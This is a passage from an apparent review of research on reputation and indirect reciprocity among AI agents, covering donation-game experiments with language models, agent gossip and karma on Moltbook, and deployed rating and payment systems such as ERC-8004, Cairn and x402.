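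The objection is stronger when applied to how cooperation begins. The altruists may have given the others someone worth cooperating with, much as the fixed helpers did for Anastassacos and colleagues' learning agents. RepuNet doesn't show that a population of purely self-interested agents would start cooperating. ALIGN does show this for some models, but its agents also had help from prompts that told them to think about the long run and mentioned that others would read about their choices.

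### Gossip that nobody asked for

In ALIGN, recipients must publish a message after every donation. RepuNet agents can decline to gossip, but the system prompts them each time. Neither experiment can show whether agents would gossip unprompted. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) looked for unprompted gossip on Moltbook, a public forum whose account holders are AI agents.

One study compared 1,500 random posts from Moltbook's first seven weeks with 1,500 from PTT, a Taiwanese forum used by people. A language model identified posts that evaluated an absent third party, which made up 2.5% of posts on Moltbook and 35.4% on PTT. Leaving out automated posts about crypto tokens raised Moltbook's figure to 5.8%. Much of PTT's gossip was about celebrities and politicians, but PTT's rate was still higher after also leaving out posts about human celebrities on both forums, at 13.8%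 compared with 5.3% on Moltbook.

About two thirds of the gossip on Moltbook was about other agents, so agents sometimes discuss each other's conduct without a researcher telling them to. When they did, they often cited quotations, screenshots or logs. People on PTT relied more on what they had seen themselves, but their gossip about peers mostly concerned relationships, which may explain the difference.

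Agents were also less likely than humans to dispute what others said. Someone challenged the original judgment in 21% of Moltbook threads and 65% of PTT threads. When an early reply agreed with the judgment, no one later challenged it in 84% of agent threads and 45% of human ones. Some corrections for coding errors narrowed the gap in challenges but did not eliminate it. The forums also differ in language and period, so differences between agents and humans may not explain the whole gap.

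If agents elsewhere are equally reluctant to disagree, a false accusation could spread more easily than it did in ALIGN, where agents had reasons to check whom they could trust. But Hua and colleagues showed that agents gossip unprompted, which is only one part of a reputation norm. They did not measure whether the agents' judgments were true, or whether criticised agents later received less help.

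## How the format of reputation information changes helping by language models

In these experiments, the information donors read about recipients has ranged from a single word to a log of every message in the group. Its format limits which norms a donor can follow and affects how much work it takes to follow them.

Suppose Cara helped Dan in round 1 and Eva in round 2, then refused to help Ana in round 3. Ana had refused to help Ben in round 2, and Ben had helped Eva in round 1. The table shows how Cara's record might look in each format.

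| Format | What the next donor reads |
|---|---|
| Label | Cara is good. |
| Score | Cara: +1 |
| Raw history | Cara helped Dan, helped Eva and refused Ana. |
| Chain of earlier partners' acts | Cara refused Ana. Before that, Ana refused Ben. Before that, Ben helped Eva. |
| Nested history | Cara helped Dan. Cara helped Eva. Cara refused Ana, who had refused Ben, who had helped Eva. |
| Free text | Ana writes: "I asked Cara for help and got nothing. Be careful with her." |

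Cara has helped twice and then refused Ana, who had refused someone good. Someone has to choose a norm before writing a label or a score for Cara. Simple standing rates her good because of Ana's earlier refusal. Image scoring rates her bad if only her last act counts, but gives her +1 if it adds up all three acts. The raw history leaves the judgment to the donor but doesn't show why Cara refused Ana. The chain shows the reason but omits Cara's two acts of help. The nested history includes both and takes longest to read. Ana's message contains a judgment as well as a fact, and she has a grievance because Cara refused her.

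### Adding partners' histories in CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared raw histories with nested ones. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four games:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the other player 2, which makes it a two-way donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.
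- In a public goods game, three players chose whether to contribute to a common pool.
- In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense.

The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, suggested no norm, and gave the actions neutral names such as A0 and A1. Partners changed at random after every round, and there was an 80% chance of another round. Players saw the last three rounds of their own and their partner's matches. In the nested version, they also saw the earlier matches of the players their partner had met, and so on.

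These settings give a self-interested player enough reason to cooperate. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gains the player 1 point now, but loses 1 point in each of the next three rounds if those partners respond by defecting. The expected loss, weighted by the chance that each round takes place, is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 2 points.

The next table shows average points on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

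| Game | No history | Partner's own history | Nested history | Same partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Trust | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

(For scale, the average was 0.70 when players could delegate their choice to a mediator and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that changed the payoffs.)

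Reputation therefore helped, but much less than repeated play, and not at all in the traveller's dilemma. Nested histories gave lower scores than plain ones in every game, although nearly two thirds of the difference comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. All six models earned less with nested histories, but they were playing one another, so their results are not independent.

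Reputation also failed to protect some of the more cooperative players. With nested histories, the reasoning version of Gemini averaged 0.95 points in the public goods game. Everyone gets 1 point if nobody contributes, so it must have contributed while others did not.

### Avoiding defectors without rewarding cooperators

The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers with no history.

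However, newcomers existed only in the first round, before any model had seen a defection, so the comparison mixes the effect of a partner's record with the effect of the model's earlier experience in the game. Also, a partner who cooperated in the last round may have defected in the round before.

Another language model checked the players' stated reasons for their choices. In the reputation games, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, and none appealed to reciprocity. This suggests that the models used the records more to avoid being exploited than to reward good conduct. Some of the cooperation may have been direct reciprocity, since random matching can pair the same two players again, as in the sample prompt, where a player is about to meet its partner from the previous round.

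### Shorter histories

Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the history only in the prisoner's dilemma. The table uses the same scale as before.

| Rounds shown | Partner's own history | Nested history |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Three | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Four | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Two rounds worked best in both formats, but four rounds did no worse than three. With two rounds, nested histories scored slightly higher than plain ones, though this difference could also be due to chance. CoopEval is therefore not good evidence that second-order information always reduces cooperation.

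Scores also tended to be higher when another round was less likely, although players then have less reason to protect a reputation. The scoring method may explain part of this. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each one by the chance of reaching it. The first round counts for about 30% of the score when the chance of continuing is 0.7, but for little more than 10% when it is 0.9. If cooperation fades after the first round, the same behaviour gets a higher score at 0.7.

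In theory, nested histories should help because players can use them to recognise justified refusals. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a version of standing can then sustain cooperation in an equilibrium with credible threats, meaning threats that players would want to carry out. But their proof requires an unlimited history. For histories of only the last few rounds, they prove a weaker result that holds for both formats and does not require credible threats. The players in the experiment saw only recent rounds, so those given nested histories had more to read without the full theoretical advantage.

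### A longer chain of donations

Vallinder and Hughes got the opposite result when they cut the chain of donations their agents could see from three to one. Cooperation then grew less over the generations in Claude's populations and did not grow at all in Gemini's.

They suggest that donors may need second-order information to follow more complex norms, or that a longer chain may give donors a better idea of how generous the population is. The published strategies fit the second explanation better. For example, the first-generation Claude strategy that averages the three donations in the chain gets an estimate of the population's generosity that is less sensitive to one unusual donor.

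A control could separate the explanations by showing donors the recipient's last donation and two donations by unrelated players. Donors would then have the same amount of information about the population but no second-order information about the recipient. If cooperation grew as much as it did with the full chain, the chain's value would not depend on justified refusal.

Vallinder and Hughes chose a short chain partly because their models could not use complete histories in informal trials. Their result therefore supports adding a little context to a single donation, but not showing the complete history.

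### Signals with and without an agreed meaning

Zhu and colleagues tested a different format change in ALIGN, where recipients normally write public messages about donors. They replaced each message with a single digit, 1 or 0. In one version, they told all the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In the other, they left the agents to work out what the digits meant. The table shows how often donors helped in the endless game.

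| Model | Free text | Digit with agreed meaning | Digit without agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% |
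| Average | 86% | 77% | 43% |

There is only weak evidence that written gossip works better than digits with an agreed meaning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that digits can't fully replace gossip, because four models helped less even when the digits' meaning was agreed. But those models varied a lot between runs, and there were only five runs of each. The largest fall, Qwen's, was 33 percentage points, with a standard error of about 28 points.

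The evidence that agreement matters is much stronger. Without agreement, helping fell from 99% to 20% in o4-mini and from 81% to 10% in Llama.

In one example from o4-mini, the donor refused to help because there was no convention that would turn a good signal into future help. The recipient then sent a 0 to warn others, just as the agreed meaning would have required. Both agents were copies of the same model and may well have read the digits the same way, but a donor also needs to expect others to read them that way and act on them.

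Language models can interpret written gossip because they learned what praise and complaints mean from human text. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may depend on this prior learning. Free text may therefore work well because its meaning is already shared, rather than because it contains extra detail.

### A one-word label

De Melo, Feng and colleagues found in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026) that even one word about a partner can affect cooperation. They told each model that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The model then played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with that partner, who followed either a generous or an exploitative script. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face, which could express an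 emotion such as joy, regret or anger.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 62% of the time with partners labelled cooperative and 42% with those labelled competitive. The partner's behaviour mattered far more than the label, as the models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

A wrong label could still do lasting harm. GPT-5.2 remained more cautious than the other two models toward generous partners with a bad label. Among the older models in the study, GPT-4o was worst at correcting a misleading label and Claude 3.5 was best.

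Labels also seemed to influence models more than people. In the older models, the label accounted for 14% to 66% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with under 2% in people. But people's behaviour varied more for other reasons, so the same change in cooperation would look smaller in people on this measure.

Most of this is not evidence of indirect reciprocity. The label described answers to a questionnaire, not how the partner had treated anyone. It could also help a model predict how the partner would behave over the next 20 rounds, so even a selfish player would have reason to use it.

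The last round is more informative because cooperating in it brings no future benefit. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, whatever the label. Gemini 3 always cooperated when the label was good, but when the label was bad, its choice depended partly on the partner's expression. Of the three, only Gemini 3 seems to have treated a partner better because of the label when it had nothing to gain.

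A number may influence models even when it measures nothing useful. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a related study in which models were told how similar they were to their partner. They generally cooperated more when the similarity score was higher, and it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. The study tested similarity scores rather than reputation scores, but agents might trust a meaningless reputation score in the same way.

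### Why more detail helped in one experiment and not another

The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, copies of one older model passed strategies on over generations, so a small advantage from a longer chain had time to grow. CoopEval measured mixed groups in a single game. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection, which raised the score for repeated play from 0.59 to 0.99, but they could not apply their method to reputation.

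How each prompt presented second-order information may also matter. A chain grows by one entry per step, while a nested history in a two-player game contains 3 entries per player for two rounds, 7 for three and 15 for four. Many of these entries are repeats. For example, the sample prompt in CoopEval uses 14 entries to describe six different matches. Tewolde suggests the extra detail may have become clutter. Milinski gave a similar reason why people rely on simple scores.

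Clutter is probably not the whole explanation. Players did no worse with four rounds of nested history than with three, even though four rounds had twice as many entries. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice if the partner cooperates. Players averaged 4.9 of a possible 5 points with nested histories and 3.7 without any history, so the format did not prevent cooperation when they had nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

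In ALIGN, several models helped almost every time, even though the log can reach 35 messages by the last round. Those messages would have been mostly praise, which is easier to interpret than a mixed record.

More history can also change what donors think of the population. Suppose a cautious donor refuses to help if any entry it reads shows a refusal. If each entry has a 20% chance of showing one, the donor refuses 36% of the time after reading two entries, 49% after three and 79% after seven. If the chance is only 2%, it refuses 4%, 6% and 13% of the time. Extra history would then do little harm among the fairly generous agents in Claude's populations, but much more among CoopEval's models, which often defected from the start.

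Finally, donors need to agree on how to interpret second-order information. Tewolde points out that CoopEval's agents saw histories but had no way to settle on a shared norm. If players disagree about whether a refusal was justified, the one who refused can't know whether it will harm their reputation. This explanation has the best support, because ALIGN changed the agreed meaning of the digits without changing the digits themselves. But ALIGN tested agreement about whether a signal was good or bad, which is simpler than agreement about whether a refusal was justified.

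### Changing the format and nothing else

A better experiment would give every donor the same facts and vary only the format. It could use the four recipients from the earlier test, including Cara, who refused someone bad, and Ana, who refused someone good. As before, all four would have the same wealth, and the donor's choice would be private.

Each donor would read what the recipient did and what the recipient's partner had done before, written as a nested list, a chain, or a short message in neutral language. Labels and scores can't hold all these facts, so the researcher would add a label or score to the full record. Any change in helping would then come from the label or score, as in Sommerfeld's experiment with planted comments.

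The main measure would be how much more often donors help Cara than Ana, because this difference distinguishes simple standing from image scoring. If the difference is large when the reputation information is presented as a chain but disappears when it is presented as a nested list, the format has changed the norm that the agent appears to follow.

Several additions would help identify the reason:

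- Separate copies of the model would answer factual questions, such as whether Ana had helped Ben. If they answer correctly but donors still treat Cara and Ana alike, a failure to understand the text is unlikely to be the cause.
- Some records would include irrelevant matches between strangers. If these reduce the gap as much as a nested history does, length is probably the problem.
- The irrelevant matches would show mostly help in some records and mostly refusals in others, to test whether donors are reacting to the population as a whole.
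- Half of the prompts would state that everyone treats the refusal of a bad person as justified. If this restores the gap, the donors could read the record but lacked an agreed norm.

The researcher should then run whole populations in each format to see whether the resulting reputations make cooperation worthwhile, since one-off choices can only show how a donor reads a record.

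## Reputation in deployed agent systems and in mixed groups of people and machines

Outside the laboratory, AI agents already have ratings, payment histories and karma scores. Researchers have analysed millions of these records but have hardly measured indirect reciprocity. Most of the evidence shows only that ratings exist, or that customers look for good suppliers.

### A registry that anyone can write to

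ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent identities and feedback, went live in January 2026. In the original proposal (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent accepting a task would authorise the client to rate it. The deployed version doesn't require this authorisation. Any account except the agent's owner or operator can rate it, and proof of payment is optional.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

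| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
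| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. Some of these reviewers may be unconnected, since strangers who use the same exchange might share a source. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores with the same labels. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents use to buy services.

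Counting only ratings on a 100-point scale, a single top rating would lift the median agent's average above 90. The study did not examine whether anyone uses these scores to choose agents.

The registry also records little that would support a norm of justified refusal. The original proposal let clients rate an agent only if it had accepted their task, so refusals were not recorded. Anyone can now report a refusal, but there is no standard way to record the reputation of the agent that was refused.

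### Ratings as shared memory

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, propose that agents pool what they learn about tools, data sources and each other. In their system, Cairn, an agent looks something up before using it and submits a "rating event" afterwards. The event contains a score from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight for the strength of the evidence, such as 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection alone. It can also include written reasons and separate scores for accuracy, speed, cost, reliability, safety, and how sparingly what was rated uses the text a model processes and the space in its working memory.

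Cairn combines these events into a reputation that starts at 0.5. One rating of zero lowers it only to about 0.46, because Cairn gives little weight to a single report. Ratings lose half their influence every three days. The formula doesn't include the reputation of whoever the agent dealt with, so Cairn's norm is closest to image scoring.

Cairn is in use on a small scale. Chard and colleagues tested its search function on 933 events about 218 tools and data sources. To rate agents, they had a language model score about three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. The model had not interacted with those agents, so the test shows that it can produce ratings but not that agents use such ratings to decide how to treat each other.

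### Whom agents pay

Payments are better evidence of what agents choose. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The median payment was one cent.

Ramji and colleagues tested how well past payments predict the next new provider a buyer will pay. Ranking providers by their number of customers put the right one first for 3.7% of buyers. A better method found other customers of the providers a buyer had already paid and looked at whom else those customers paid. It put the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers.

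This doesn't show that buyers consulted anyone's record, since agents that do similar work need similar services. Even if buyers did consult records, they may only have wanted good service, like the buyers in ALIGN's market.

*Diagon* (2026) simulated a labour market in which language-model agents hired each other. Pairs of agents traded in both directions far more often than chance would predict, which is closer to direct than indirect reciprocity. Employers with better payment histories ended up richer. Their reputation may have attracted good workers, but richer agents can also afford to pay better.

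### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook has a karma score modelled on Reddit's. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026, and found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got a response. Posts by agents with the most karma got a response 96% of the time, while those by newcomers with no karma were almost entirely ignored.

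Moltbook ranks posts by votes, so agents that seemed to favour those with good reputations may have just responded to whichever posts appeared first. Agents with negative karma also averaged 63 comments per post, well above the site's average, which is hard to reconcile with a norm of refusing to help those with bad reputations. An agent also gives up almost nothing by commenting, so a comment is a poor substitute for a donation.

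Karma is also a poor measure of how well an agent behaves. In Chard and colleagues' test, the quality of an agent's comments was unrelated to its karma (r = 0.02). Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97% of comments got no upvotes. They attribute this to the instructions that agents fetched from Moltbook about every 30 minutes, which listed commenting, but not voting, as an explicit step.

Studies disagree about whether agents with more karma have more followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.43) and interprets it as trust, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found none (r = 0.001). A few extreme accounts can greatly change a correlation, and the agent with the most karma in the second study had 235,000 points and only four posts. Neither correlation shows why agents followed other accounts.

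Reputation can't make agents cooperate if they don't respond to it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback from the community had little influence on what Moltbook's agents wrote next.

### One machine among people

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled the effect of adding a machine to a human population. Their 100 simulated people keep private opinions and copy strategies that earn more. In a fraction τ of interactions, a person meets an artificial agent whose strategy never changes. People judge each other by one of the four main norms, but judge the machine only by whether it helps. Pires and Santos base this on research suggesting that people judge machines by their actions and other people by their intentions.

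Cooperation without the machine was near zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, and below 65% under image scoring. A machine that helped only people it considered good could raise cooperation under all four norms. A small τ was enough under image scoring and simple standing, but under stern judging and shunning cooperation stayed low until τ passed a threshold, then became almost universal.

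The machine plays partly the same role as the fixed agents that Anastassacos and colleagues placed among their learners. If it identifies helpers perfectly, people do better by helping when τ is greater than c/b, even if they ignore reputations.

The machine also changes what people think of each other. Everyone judges it by its last act alone, so they mostly agree about its reputation, and therefore about anyone who helps or refuses it. Disagreement fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning, where people had previously agreed that almost everyone was bad. Agreement of that kind isn't useful, because it doesn't help people tell helpers from refusers.

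Once cooperation took hold, most people helped everybody and left it to the machine to refuse help, so cooperation depended on how the machine behaved. A machine that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) reports that unconditionally helpful machines also undermine cooperation when reputations are public. Both results come from models and still need testing with people.

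### Children and a robot

*Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 131 children aged 8 to 10 and analyses data from 116 of them. Each child watched a robot play a game with another child, then played it with the robot. Both players started with three toy bricks and chose whether to play them or keep them. If both played their bricks, each ended up with five, but if only one did, that player lost all three.

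Among children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% played their bricks, compared with 36% of those who had seen it keep its own. The children took account of how the robot had treated someone else. But a selfish child would also play if they thought the robot was more than 60% likely to play, because that chance of getting five bricks is worth more on average than a guaranteed three. The experiment is therefore better evidence that children use a robot's record to predict its behaviour than that they reward it for being kind. The children also all came from one school, and a researcher controlled the robot from outside the room.

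Neto and colleagues then simulated three simple learning algorithms in the robot's place, playing with partners who cooperated at the same rates as the children. Two learned to cooperate more than 90% of the time, and the third about 60%. Machines might therefore learn to cooperate from how people react to them, but the result depends on the learning algorithm.

### New names and copied agents

In most of the games, each player has one fixed identity. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days of its launch, but security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

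If newcomers start with a good reputation, a donor can refuse to help, take a new name and still receive 5 points next time. Treating newcomers as bad until they help somebody prevents this, but honest newcomers then have to give help before they can receive it.

*Tempting the Agent* analyses when an agent would sacrifice its reputation to profit from cheating. A better reputation brings more business, which gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if the lost future earnings, plus the cost of starting again, exceed what it could steal now. Requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats makes cheating less attractive, but also makes honest work more expensive.

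Forgetting old ratings can have the same effect as a new name. Under Cairn's formula, an agent that gets 30 ratings of zero at once sees its score fall to about 0.07. After a month without new ratings, the score is back at 0.5, the same as a newcomer's.

When agents can be copied, it is unclear who should own a reputation. Of the ERC-8004 agents with usable descriptions, 98,702 shared only 14,530 distinct texts, so many may be near-copies. A warning about one copy doesn't protect anyone from the others if each has its own record, but if they share a record, one faulty copy damages the reputation of all of them. Owners can also transfer an ERC-8004 identity with its ratings attached, so an agent may have a good record for work it didn't do.

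Copies of a machine that share opinions avoid disagreements, but they also share mistakes. Pires and Santos assume in their model that when one copy makes an error, every copy makes it.

### False ratings and invisible refusals

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that ratings include evidence of a real transaction. It also suggests replacing averages with medians and counting reviewers who share a funding source as one reviewer.

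Requiring proof of payment would not by itself stop false ratings, because owners can pay their own agents from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. Ramji and colleagues' method makes this harder by counting only connections that pass through providers the buyer already pays, so fake customers must spend real money at those providers. In simulations, manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard method that counts shared customers. *AgentValve* (2026) also uses networks of trust, and limits how much trust a group can receive from honest agents no matter how many fake accounts it creates.

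A payment shows only that a deal took place, and outsiders usually can't see the work itself. A refusal leaves no payment, so reputations based on payments can't distinguish an agent that refuses to help cheats from one that nobody has asked for help.

### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

A group can also use reputation to help its own members and harm everyone else. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that worked properly only for members of their clique, gave each other perfect ratings and rated all outsiders zero. This could sustain indirect reciprocity very well within the clique. Cairn could detect such cliques while they were a minority, but its detection rate fell sharply once they no longer were. It also wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents when agents that slandered everyone approached half the population.

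Exclusion can be unfair even when the raters are honest. In one simulation, agents dealt only with partners that had a score of at least 0.5 and enough ratings to support it. The system's accuracy at identifying liars, on a measure that combines missed liars and false alarms, was only 0.07 out of 1. It was 0.94 when agents chose partners at random, but with better odds for those with higher scores. A strict cutoff stops evidence from accumulating, because agents that nobody hires get no new ratings. It also leaves newcomers and wrongly condemned agents with little chance to prove themselves. Giving low-rated agents occasional work avoids this, though some clients will get bad service.

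Protection against fake accounts can also shut out newcomers. Ramji and colleagues' method gives no rating to a provider that shares no customers with the buyer's existing providers, even if its work is good.

Pires and Santos state that their results are not an argument for algorithmic discrimination and apply only to reputations based purely on cooperation. Deployed scores often include other measures. ERC-8004 ratings, for example, mix judgments of quality with response times and revenue, so an agent could lose work for responding slowly or earning little even if it had never treated anyone badly.
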